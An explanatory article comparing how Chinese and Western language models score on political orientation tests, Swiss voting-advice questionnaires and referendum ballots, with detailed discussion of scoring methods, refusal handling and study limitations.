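# Political orientation tests applied to Chinese and Western language models

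## What political orientation tests are and how a language model takes one

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that uses a person's answers to political statements to describe their political position as a point on a chart, a set of percentages or a ranking of parties. Since the winter of 2022–23, researchers have also given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. At first they mostly tested models from one American company, OpenAI. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the twelve studies that had used the best-known test by February 2024. All twelve had tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, only five had tested any other model, and the review's summaries mention a Chinese model only once. Comparisons between countries came later, as Chinese companies released many models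 of their own. These comparisons classify a model by its developer's country, not by the language of the conversation, so a model from Hangzhou counts as Chinese even when a researcher questions it in English.

### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001. The political journalist Wayne Brittenden founded the site, and Pace News Ltd holds the copyright. The test consists of 62 one-sentence statements: 7 on one's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. The taker responds to each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree"; there is no neutral option. The Political Compass treats left and right as "essentially a measure of economics" and adds a second, social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from -10 to +10. Most language models score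 negative on both, which places them in the left-libertarian region, meaning economically egalitarian and socially permissive. The site describes its test as applicable to "all democracies", which does not cover takers from one-party states.

The social axis covers topics as varied as spanking, the death penalty, abstract art, state surveillance and sex outside marriage, so a person who distrusts the police but disapproves of premarital sex will score somewhere in the middle. SapplyValues, a test of 46 statements, addresses this by using three axes: economics, state authority and cultural progressivism. *SapplyValues Political Test*, on the quiz website IDRlabs, describes it as a development of 8values, while *Primo SapplyValues*, an amateur variant, describes the original as a copy of an older "Sapply" compass with the 8values interface.

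8values dates from 2017. It has 70 statements and four axes, each running between two values: economic (equality versus markets), diplomatic (nation versus globe), civil (liberty versus authority) and societal (tradition versus progress). Because its licence allows anyone to alter it, several versions circulate, and two studies that report 8values scores may have used different questionnaires. CelebrityTypes describes its *8 Values Political Test* as a modified version, and *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites the copy at IDRlabs.

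Voting advice applications come from more reputable sources. Political scientists or public bodies write them for a particular election, using statements on disputed policies, and the parties or candidates answer the same statements as the voters. The Dutch Kieskompas, which began at the VU Amsterdam in 2007, uses 30 propositions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, uses 38. It gives two points when the voter and party agree, one when only one of them is neutral, and none when they are opposed, then reports the percentage of agreement with each party. These applications have the advantage of comparing respondents with actual politicians, but the comparison is limited to the politics of one country, such as Germany, the Netherlands or Switzerland.

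### How agreement becomes a coordinate

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the coordinates that came back. On 50 sets that they had held out of the fitting, the model's predictions were off by about 0.003 points on a scale of 20, so for practical purposes they have recovered the rule. It is a sum:

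economic score = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₁₈(a₁₈)

Here aᵢ is the option chosen on the i-th economic statement and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points that this option carries. Eighteen statements feed the economic axis, 43 feed the social axis, and none feeds both. The remaining one, on whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, has no effect on either score. (An earlier reconstruction by Gurgurov and colleagues put the counts at 17 and 45.)

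*PRISM* (2024), a method for auditing language models, gives "The freer the market, the freer the people" as an example of an economic item. If a taker strongly disagrees with this statement and scores -4.00 on the economic axis, changing that one answer to "strongly agree" would move the economic score to the right. Across the economic items, this switch changes the score by between 0.75 and 1.38 points, with a mean of 1.11. With the mean change, and the other 61 answers left the same, the taker's economic score would be -2.89 and the social score would not change. Switching a social item has a smaller effect, 0.47 points on average, because many more items share an axis of the same length.

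This arithmetic matters for a comparison with China. None of the 62 statements names a country, a government or a leader. One is about whether a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding the arguments that slow down a democracy. Its subject suggests that it belongs to the social axis. If so, moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by at most 0.57 points, and two models could give opposite extreme answers about one-party rule and still appear next to each other on the chart.

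8values works in a similar way, except that its code is public. Each statement has a weight on one or more axes. "Strongly agree" counts the weight in full, "agree" counts half of it, "neutral" counts nothing, and the two forms of disagreement count the same amounts with the opposite sign. If s is the sum on an axis and M the largest sum possible, the percentage for one of the two opposed values is

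100 × (M + s) / 2M

An entirely neutral test-taker has s = 0 and scores 50 per cent on every axis. A high economic score in 8values usually means more equality, so left-wing test-takers score high there but negative on the economic axis of the Political Compass.

Neither midpoint is the position of an average citizen. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to treat the origin of the Political Compass as the centre of public opinion in any society, and that the test's statements seem to have changed little since 2001. A score shows a taker's position relative to other takers of the same test.

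### Giving the test to a model

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. Given a political statement, a base model may continue it as an editorial, a forum argument or an exam paper, since its training text contains all of these. In the second stage, post-training, the developer tunes the model on example answers and on feedback from people or other programs until it behaves like an assistant with fairly settled habits. Röttger and colleagues argue that post-training in principle makes it meaningful to ask about a model's own opinions, because it gives the model default positions.

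Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave all three online tests to 26 post-trained models, five of them Chinese, and printed their instructions in full. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before any question, they describe the task as a standardised test for academic research, add "This is NOT about your personal beliefs", and require the model to reply only with "sd", "d", "a" or "sa" (strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree). The test statement follows in a separate message. The model may not explain or abstain, which makes this a forced choice. A script then reads the code (the parsing step), enters the matching answer on the test's official website, and copies the site's scores at the end. Each model took each test ten times, with its memory cleared each time, which produced 780 completed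 questionnaires.

The line about personal beliefs is presumably meant to prevent the standard reply that an AI has none. It also makes the rating harder to interpret, because a model that followed it literally would not be giving its own position.

Each model took the test ten times because chatbots choose their words partly at random. DeepSeek-V3 received the same economic score on the Political Compass in all ten runs, while the scores of MiniMax-01, another Chinese model, had a standard deviation of 0.89 points. Repeating an identical prompt measures only this random variation, but changing the prompt's wording can also move a score. Debevc and colleagues remove the randomness by computing the expected coordinate from the probability that the model assigns to each of the four options, and they do this over 300 variations of the prompt. This method requires access to the model's internal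 probabilities, so they tested two model families that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

Ten of the twelve studies reviewed by Röttger and colleagues pressed models to choose one of the offered answers. In their own experiments, from January 2024, Röttger and colleagues first offered the four options without requiring a choice. Four of the ten models, three of them versions of GPT, never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant, a model from the French company Mistral, failed on about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then gradually increased the pressure, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that otherwise the questioner would lose his job and his grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied and GPT-4 hardly ever did, while Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompts included threats.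 These models are now old, and the 780 completed questionnaires suggest that a strict answer format is enough for more recent ones.

The alternative is open-ended elicitation, in which the model writes freely and a person or another model then classifies the stance of the text. Röttger and colleagues asked models to write blog posts, newspaper commentaries and replies to a podcast host on the same 62 statements, and to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then labelled each text "agree", "disagree" or "neither". On 200 texts that the researchers had also labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs in 99 per cent of cases for one of the two models tested and in all cases for the other. These labels don't record the strength of agreement, so they can't be converted into a Political Compass coordinate without further assumptions. But the format is closer to the uses that raise concerns about political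 bias, because people do ask chatbots to write things and hardly ever give them multiple-choice surveys. One weakness matters more when comparing countries, which is that the classifying model may be influenced by where it was made, and so may classify an essay on Taiwan less reliably than one on tax.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Only a minority of unusable answers are refusals in the strict sense of declining to answer. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 100 unusable answers by hand and found that 63 argued both sides of the statement, 22 argued one side, and only 6 refused outright, although 95 included a remark that an AI has no opinions. The Political Compass has no option for any of these responses, so the researcher has to decide what to enter.

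Kamal and colleagues discarded the whole questionnaire whenever a model left a statement unanswered, and kept 2,693 of a planned 2,880. The remaining scores include no made-up answers, but they under-represent the models that most often left statements unanswered. Röttger and colleagues review two studies that used other methods. David Rozado's 2024 study repeated each question up to ten times and then picked an answer at random. A 2023 paper by Sasuke Fujimoto and Kazuhiro Takemoto asked each question twenty times, took the most frequent valid answer, and settled ties in favour of the most biased one.

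These rules shift the score in different directions. Debevc and colleagues show that random answers average out at the centre of the Political Compass. If a model would have scored -4 on the economic axis, but the researcher fills in a quarter of its answers at random, it will score about -3 on average, provided that the gaps are spread evenly across the statements. The model will look more moderate only because it left more statements unanswered. Breaking ties towards the most biased answer moves the score away from the centre instead. A fixed reply also affects the score, because agreement with these particular statements has a political meaning. A model that agrees with everything will therefore score closer to an edge of the chart.

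SapplyValues and 8values offer a neutral answer, and a cautious model could choose it every time and score at the midpoint. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore allowed it only for statements that are truly ambiguous or impossible to judge. This keeps the models' scores distinct, but it can force a model to take a side when neutrality may have been its considered position.

Replacing a model's refusals with random answers assumes that the refusals are spread evenly across topics, which is doubtful for Chinese models. If a model readily answers questions about taxes and marriage but declines those about one-party rule, its refusal is itself a result, and a random answer would hide it.

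### Chinese developers and the rules they work under

A few developers recur in the comparisons. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Zhipu makes GLM, and the search company Baidu makes ERNIE. DeepSeek and MiniMax make models named after themselves. All six have released at least some models with open weights, so anyone can download the numerical parameters and run those models on their own machines.

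A downloaded model differs from the company's chatbot in China, even when they share a name. The operator of a hosted service can add its own system prompt, screen questions before the model receives them, and block or replace an answer before the user reads it. The downloaded weights include none of these controls, only the effects of training and post-training. Sakhawat and colleagues reached all their models through OpenRouter, an American intermediary that passes requests on to hosting companies, so they tested the models as served there and not the Chinese consumer apps.

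The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy, freedom and equality. It forbids content that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, damages the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred, along with violent, obscene and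 false content that other laws prohibit, and it requires developers to take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose data and design models. When illegal content appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it and correct the model, by further training among other means. Such training changes the model's weights, so the rules can also affect people who use the model abroad.

The political prohibitions in Article 4 protect the Chinese state, its system and its territory. They have no evident bearing on whether the rich pay too much tax or whether cannabis should be legal, and the general tests consist mostly of such questions. Most Chinese and Western models give much the same answers to these questions, which name no particular country. Their answers differ on questions about China's own leaders, territory and record, and the size of the difference depends on the language and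 form of the question.

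## Where Chinese and Western models land on the Political Compass and similar tests

### The first large survey

*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), the first large survey of chatbots on political tests, gave eleven tests, including the Political Compass and 8values, to 24 conversational models between December 2023 and January 2024. It was not designed to compare countries, and of the models Rozado names in describing the sample, only Alibaba's Qwen is Chinese. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. Rozado put each statement to the model in a new conversation, between an opening and a closing phrase that his script drew at random from two lists. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to one of the permitted answers. Rozado also classified 119 of the replies himself and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93 per cent of them.

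The models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and -4.19 on the social axis. On 8values they leaned towards equality, internationalism, liberty and progress. But the Political Spectrum Quiz, another online test, showed no significant lean on its authoritarian-libertarian axis, and the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrists. Rozado could not explain the Nolan result and took it as a reason to examine the validity of such tests more closely. The models were the same throughout, so either the tests measure different things or some of them measure badly.

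GPT-4 gave unusable replies about a third of the time, mostly by claiming to have no political preferences. Rozado retried these and had to fill in a random answer for only 105 of 96,240 statements, so the random answers can hardly have affected his averages. The retries could have mattered more, because they record only what a model that often declines to answer says when it does answer.

Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored close to the centre. He calls these results inconclusive because random answers also score close to the centre, 42 per cent of the base models' replies were unusable, and GPT-3.5's classification of the rest often differed from his own. The results therefore don't establish that the leaning appears only in post-training.

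### Coordinates of Chinese and Western models

By late 2025, a study could include enough Chinese models to compare them with Western ones. The 26 models Sakhawat and colleagues tested include five Chinese ones: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, LongCat-Flash from the delivery company Meituan, MiniMax-01, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The other 21 come from American, Canadian and French companies. All 26 took the three tests under the same strict answer format, but only the Political Compass prompt includes the line about personal beliefs.

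The table gives each model's average over its ten runs. A positive authority score on SapplyValues favours state authority, and a positive progressive score favours cultural change. The 8values column shows the percentage for liberty rather than authority. Sakhawat and colleagues did not compare countries, so the last two rows are new calculations from their published scores.

| Model (developer) | Political Compass, economic | Political Compass, social | SapplyValues, authority | SapplyValues, progressive | 8values, liberty |
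|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | -2.7 | -4.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 59 |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | -2.8 | -2.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 54 |
| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | -2.0 | -3.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | -4.0 | -4.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | -4.1 | -4.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | -5.4 | -6.1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 63 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | -4.6 | -5.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 60 |
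| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | -6.5 | -7.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 72 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | -0.4 | -5.8 | -4.4 | 5.9 | 68 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral) | -2.5 | -3.4 | -0.2 | 2.8 | 51 |
| Mean of 5 Chinese models | -3.1 | -3.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 55 |
| Mean of 21 Western models | -3.8 | -4.5 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 57 |

All five Chinese models are in the left-libertarian region. So are all the Western models except Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, which scored -1.4 on the economic axis and 0.6 on the social axis. Sakhawat and colleagues report that 96.3 per cent of the models are left-libertarian, but 25 out of 26 is 96.2 per cent. Their figure matches 26 out of 27, so perhaps a twenty-seventh model is missing from the published tables. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. The 26 models average -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.32 on the social axis, almost the same as Rozado's 24 older models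 two years earlier.

On both axes the Chinese average is about 0.7 points nearer the centre than the Western average. This gap is very small: on the economic axis, fully reversing one answer out of eighteen would move a score by more. The gap is also small compared with the differences within each group. For example, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both American, are six points apart on the economic axis. If one treats the models as random samples from their two groups, the 95 per cent interval for the economic gap runs from about -0.4 to 1.8, and the interval for the social gap also includes zero.

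Another reason to doubt the gap is that it clearly depends on how many models each company has in the sample. The five Chinese models come from five companies, but 15 of the 21 Western models come from OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the Western average mostly describes those three. If each company counts once, with its models averaged first, the nine Western companies average -3.13 and -3.78, the same as the five Chinese companies, though the agreement to two decimal places is a coincidence.

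Sakhawat and colleagues also found that models available only through a company's own service were more culturally progressive than models with open weights, scoring 4.5 against 2.6 on SapplyValues. Their significance test treats ten runs of one model as ten independent observations, which greatly overstates the certainty, but the difference is large. They list four of the five Chinese models as open. These four average -3.4 and -3.9 on the Political Compass, slightly further from the centre than the nine open Western models, which average -3.3 and -3.1.

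8values shows no consistent gap either. The Chinese models average 68.4 per cent for economic equality and the Western models 67.6. The Chinese models also score no more nationalist than the Western ones. On the axis between nation and globe, they average 60.8 per cent for the globe, compared with 60.3 for the Western models.

### The same models in other studies

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) places a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, furthest left among the models it compares. In English, Qwen-2.5 scored -6.3 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and -6.0 on the social axis. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all scored about -5.7 on the economic axis, and Mistral Large scored -4.9. Only GPT-5.2 was more libertarian than Qwen-2.5, and only slightly.

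GPT-4o appears in both studies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues place it at -5.7 and -5.3, and Sakhawat and colleagues at -2.8 and -4.9. Both asked the model to choose from the same four answers, in English and without assigning it a political identity. They used different prompts, slightly different randomness settings and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. Sakhawat and colleagues took their scores from the official website, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues calculated theirs with weights from an earlier study. Any of these differences could have caused the 2.9-point gap in GPT-4o's economic scores, which is four times the gap between the Chinese and Western averages. One therefore cannot compare a Chinese model's score from one study with a Western model's score from another.

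The order of the models also depends on the prompt language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test in Spanish and French and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the pairwise rankings reversed relative to English, although some of these reversals involve models with nearly equal scores. Qwen-2.5's economic score hardly changed, at -6.3 in English and Spanish and -6.0 in French. But it went from the furthest left of the five models in English to the fourth furthest left in French, because GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large all moved left.

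In a smaller replication, *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) tested eight models, including two from one Chinese company. They asked the models only to agree or disagree with the statements of the Political Compass. People and language models labelled the direction of each statement, and the answers were scored from -1 to 1, where -1 on the economic axis means agreeing with every left-wing statement and rejecting every right-wing one. These scores are not Political Compass coordinates, because the scoring leaves out the strength of each answer and gives every statement on an axis equal weight.

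All eight models scored negative on both axes. DeepSeek-R1 scored -0.92 on the economic axis and -0.77 on the social axis. Its economic score tied with those of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 as the most left-wing in the group. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a smaller model for programming, scored -0.57 and -0.39, and its economic score was the closest to the centre. The two DeepSeek models therefore span the sample's whole economic range, with the models from Google and OpenAI between them. If that much variation is normal within a company, five models are too few to represent a country.

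### Whether the social axis measures views of the state

None of the five Chinese models scores as authoritarian on the social axis, which is surprising because they have to satisfy Chinese regulators. A simple explanation would be that this axis hardly measures attitudes to state power. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' social scores with their scores on SapplyValues, which scores authority and culture separately.

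The correlation coefficient is 1 when two scores rise together in a straight line, -1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across the models' average scores, the Political Compass social axis has a correlation of 0.05 with SapplyValues authority and -0.64 with the SapplyValues progressive axis, so more culturally progressive models tend to score as more libertarian on the Political Compass. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the social axis mostly measures cultural traditionalism. If so, DeepSeek-V3's score of -4.1 mainly reflects relaxed views on sex, religion and the family, and conflicts little with a deferential attitude to governments.

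With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval runs from about -0.34 to 0.43 for the correlation of 0.05, and from about -0.82 to -0.34 for the correlation of -0.64. The data are therefore compatible with a modest positive relation between the social axis and SapplyValues authority, but not with the strong one that two measures of the same trait should show. Grok 4 also has a large influence on this correlation. It scored -4.4 on authority, while no other model scored below -0.5. Leaving it out changes the correlation, recalculated from the published averages, from slightly positive to about -0.2.

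A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the SapplyValues authority axis is a sound measure of authority. Sakhawat and colleagues also report scores on the 8values liberty axis, which covers the same contrast, but do not compare them with the Political Compass social scores. The correlation between the two, calculated from their table, is about -0.8. This is expected if both measure liberty, since libertarian scores are negative on the Political Compass and high on 8values. SapplyValues authority and 8values liberty should also have a strong negative correlation, but it is only about -0.1. Without Grok 4 it rises to about 0.4, which means that models with higher authority scores on SapplyValues tend to have higher liberty scores on 8values. GPT-4.1, for example, has the highest SapplyValues authority score of all 26 models and the fourth-highest 8values liberty score.

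The tests disagree about which models are authoritarian. It is less clear whether SapplyValues is at fault or the Political Compass fails to measure authority. The 8values scores for liberty and cultural progress are also very closely correlated across these models, at about 0.86. The liberty axis of 8values may have the same defect that Sakhawat and colleagues attribute to the Political Compass, or models that favour cultural change may also favour civil liberty, as many people do. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Differences between the prompts may also contribute to the disagreement, since only the Political Compass prompt told the model to set its personal beliefs aside.

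This disagreement matters little for the comparison between countries, because neither authority axis shows much of a gap. On SapplyValues, the Chinese models average 1.2 and the Western models 0.6, with medians of 1.1 and 1.0. Much of the difference in averages comes from Grok 4, and without it the Western average is 0.9. GPT-4.1, IBM's Granite 3.3 and GPT-5 nano, all American, score higher on authority than any Chinese model. On 8values, the Chinese models average 55 per cent for liberty and the Western models 57 per cent.

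A separate authority axis does not show a distinctively Chinese position when the test statements name no particular state. A model could reject state surveillance in general and still defend the Chinese government's surveillance.

### Repeatable scores and robust scores

Sakhawat and colleagues describe a model's political position as a stable trait. Their main evidence is that scores varied much more between models than between runs of the same model. Differences between models accounted for 95.5 per cent of the variance (η²) on the social axis of the Political Compass and between 88 and 94 per cent on the other eight axes. This share would be 100 per cent if every model repeated its own score exactly.

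Since the prompt never changed between runs, the high share shows only that a model nearly always repeats its answers to identical questions. GPT-4o's two economic scores give reason to doubt that a model would score the same if someone reworded the prompt. A test that was biased in the same way on every run could also produce a high share.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) found that the persona a model was told to adopt affected its score far more than which model was tested. In May 2026, the study gave a 70-statement test of the 8values type to three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) and four Western ones (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3). Each model took the test ten times without a persona and ten times under each of twelve political personas, which ranged from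 a moderate economic leftist to a hardline social authoritarian. The persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the societal axis, while the identity of the model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent.

Bućan and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier figure to changes in the test's wording by Sakhawat and colleagues, but the prompts that Sakhawat and colleagues print are the same in every run. The figures differ because a share of variance depends on what the experimenter varies. Twelve personas that cover the whole political range will produce far more variation than seven chatbots without a persona, and ten identical runs will produce far less. Neither percentage measures how much a model's country of origin matters in ordinary use.

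Without a persona, six of the seven models, including all three Chinese ones, started on the economic left and the progressive side of the societal axis. Grok 4.3 was also progressive but slightly right of the economic midpoint. The Chinese models differed in how far the personas moved them. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 moved the furthest from their starting positions, by 33 points on average, and DeepSeek V3.1 moved the least, by 24, with the Western models in between. Bućan and colleagues suggest that Chinese content filtering might be limiting DeepSeek's movement. They did not test this, and the other two Chinese models moved more than any Western one, which counts against filtering as a general explanation.

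Bućan and colleagues' placement of Qwen3.6 on the left also calls for caution, because it rests on roughly 13 of the 70 statements. They allowed a neutral answer, and Qwen3.6 gave it to 82 per cent of the statements when it had no persona, compared with 6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The results of Sakhawat and colleagues would not show this pattern, because their tests discouraged neutral answers or offered none. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger tuned models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families leaned libertarian-left. They interpreted a score near the centre mainly as a sign that the answers contained little political information, rather than of moderation. If this holds more widely, a Chinese model that scores nearer the centre than an American one is not necessarily more moderate.

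### Test scores and the labelling of news

Political orientation tests would be more useful if the scores predicted how a model handles political material. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the 26 models the headlines and first paragraphs of about 1,000 English-language news articles from October to December 2025 and asked them to rate each article's political bias from far left to far right. They compared the models' ratings with those of Ground News, a website that averages the judgements of three media-monitoring organisations.

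A model's economic score had almost no relation to its errors on economic news. The correlation was 0.065, so the test score accounted for 0.4 per cent of the variation in error. On this evidence, knowing that DeepSeek-V3 is economically further left than MiniMax-01 does not help predict which of them will misjudge an article about taxes. On average, the models rated articles slightly further left than Ground News did, by 0.26 steps on a seven-step scale. The average was 0.27 for the Western models and 0.21 for the Chinese ones, which ranged from 0.05 (LongCat-Flash) to 0.39 (Kimi K2).

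The lack of a relation is weaker evidence than it looks. Ground News rates publications, not individual articles, so a neutral report in a right-wing newspaper counts as right-wing, and a model that correctly calls it neutral is marked wrong. This noise would hide a modest relation. A model could also be good at recognising slant in articles regardless of how it answers the Political Compass.

Sakhawat and colleagues also report that the models recognised 19 per cent of far-left items and only 2 per cent of far-right ones, and they suggest safety training as a possible cause. The far-left figure comes from 78 ratings, the number that 26 models would produce from three articles. Three articles are too few to show that the models treat the two extremes differently, let alone to compare Chinese and Western models.

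## Election questionnaires, opinion surveys and real referendum ballots

Unlike the Political Compass, voting advice applications show which politicians a model would side with, because parties or candidates have answered the same questions. Opinion surveys allow a similar comparison with voters. In an early attempt, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), ChatGPT took the 30-question version of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, for the 2023 national election. Seven of the twelve candidates whose answers were closest to ChatGPT's belonged to the Green Liberals, a party that combines environmental policy with free markets, or to its youth wing.

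### Swiss members of parliament as a yardstick

The fullest comparison with real politicians is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a June preprint by an independent researcher. Barmettler put all 75 Smartvote questions to 72 models between January 2025 and March 2026. He dropped one duplicate, one model with only eight answers, and four that refused more than a quarter of the questions, among them Alibaba's QVQ-72B. The remaining 66 come from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. Each model received the questions in German, with Smartvote's background notes and arguments for and against, and had to reply "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Eight questions about distributing a budget don't fit this scale, leaving 67. The models are compared with 184 of the 200 members of the National Council, the lower house,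 who answered the same questions before the 2023 election, when they were candidates of the six main parties.

Barmettler built the political space from the politicians alone. Each politician is a list of 67 numbers, and principal component analysis searches these lists for the weighting of the questions along which the politicians differ most. It then finds a second weighting, independent of the first, that captures as much as possible of the differences that remain. These two weightings are the axes of the map. Together they account for 66.8 per cent of the variation among the politicians, and the first one closely follows the usual left-right order of the parties. A model gets its place on the map from the same weights:

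position on an axis = v₁(x₁ − m₁) + v₂(x₂ − m₂) + … + v₆₇(x₆₇ − m₆₇)

Here xᵢ is the model's answer to the i-th question, mᵢ is the politicians' average answer, and vᵢ is the weight of the question on that axis. The models do not affect the weights, so the axes remain those of Swiss politics no matter how many models are added. But a question on which Swiss politicians agree gets almost no weight, so the map would hardly show a disagreement between Chinese and Western models on that question.

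All 66 models fell into one small region to the left of the average member of parliament, nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre, a moderate party of Christian democratic origin. Barmettler's own summary of the work, *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (2026), gives the displacement as a Cohen's d of 3.64. This figure is large mainly because it is measured in standard deviations between models, not between politicians, and the models are so close together. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For 37 of the 66, however, agreement did not decline steadily from left to right, usually because they agreed most with the Green Liberals.

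A model's country did not predict its position (p = 0.872). If the country labels were shuffled at random among the models, about 87 per cent of shuffles would separate the countries at least as much as the real labels do. Barmettler counts this as evidence against Buyl and colleagues' claim, based on descriptions of political figures, that models reflect the ideology of their creators.

The result doesn't prove that Chinese and Western models hold the same position. A test can detect a gap only if each group has enough members, and the preprint does not report how many of the 66 models are Chinese, where their average lies or how uncertain the gap is. The test also compares several countries at once, so differences among the other countries could hide a gap between China and the rest. The tight clustering is better evidence that any gap is small. On the left-right axis, the 66 models, including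 the Chinese ones, vary less than the members within each of four of the six parties.

A single overall position can hide differences between subjects. Across all 66 models, the lean to the left was statistically significant in 9 of 13 policy categories, all except democracy and media, security, foreign policy, and ethics. These four categories have only four to six questions each, which makes a lean harder to detect, although education showed a significant lean with only three. Barmettler did not publish a test of whether models differ by origin within each category, which would be more informative for a comparison with Chinese models than the test on the whole questionnaire.

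His earlier, informal work suggests that such a test might find differences on foreign relations. In 2025 he published the answers of four models, question by question, in *Political bias in language models*. DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash gave identical answers to 39 of the 67 questions. On five questions, the three Western models agreed with one another and DeepSeek differed. That number is not unusual, since Gemini stood alone six times and Claude five times, but three of DeepSeek's five cases were among the five questions on foreign relations. DeepSeek answered "rather no" to closer ties with the European Union and to a free-trade agreement with the United States, while the other three answered "yes" to both. It also sided with the Swiss People's Party in favour of a strict neutrality that largely gives up economic sanctions, while the Western models took a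 less definite position.

Those answers would suit a Chinese view of sanctions and Western alliances, but they are only three answers from one model, and DeepSeek gave the same answer as Gemini on cooperation with NATO. Barmettler (2025), in *Quantifying model bias through parliamentary voting alignment*, put DeepSeek R1's overall agreement at 83 per cent with the Social Democrats, 87 with the Greens and 61 with the Swiss People's Party, all within the range of the three Western models. His other page gives slightly different figures.

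### Forty-eight referenda

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, and each household receives an official booklet that explains them. Barmettler gave text from these booklets to nine leading models and asked them to vote yes or no on 48 proposals from March 2021 to March 2026, including a climate law, an electronic identity card and a ban on face coverings. He collected 5,094 responses, using four languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh) and three amounts of text, from a summary paragraph to the whole booklet with both sides' arguments. His main analysis uses the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 per cent of these prompts, which left eight models, two of them Chinese.

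The table gives the results for the summaries, as percentages. The first column of figures is the share of proposals that each model approved in German, and the last is the share on which its vote in German matched the popular result.

| Model | Voted yes | Same vote in all four languages | Matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (China) | 54 | 81 | 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (China) | 45 | 83 | 85 |
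| GPT-5.4 (United States) | 48 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (United States) | 50 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 65 | 58 | 73 |
| Grok 4.20 (United States) | 6 | 83 | 60 |
| Command A (Canada) | 50 | 77 | 79 |
| Mistral Large (France) | 17 | 50 | 71 |

Neither Chinese model has the highest or lowest figure in any column, but only Grok matched the popular result less often than DeepSeek. Language made a statistically significant difference only for Llama and Mistral. Mistral approved 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, but it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh approval figure is based on about 28 votes.

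Barmettler compared the ballots with the questionnaire by ordering the six parties from left to right and computing, for each model, the rank correlation between a party's place in this order and the model's agreement with it. For the referenda, agreement means the share of proposals on which the model voted as the party had officially recommended. The correlation is negative if agreement falls towards the right and positive if it rises. It averaged -0.77 across the eight models on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. All eight models had a higher correlation on the referenda, which gives p = 0.008, the smallest value the test can produce with eight pairs.

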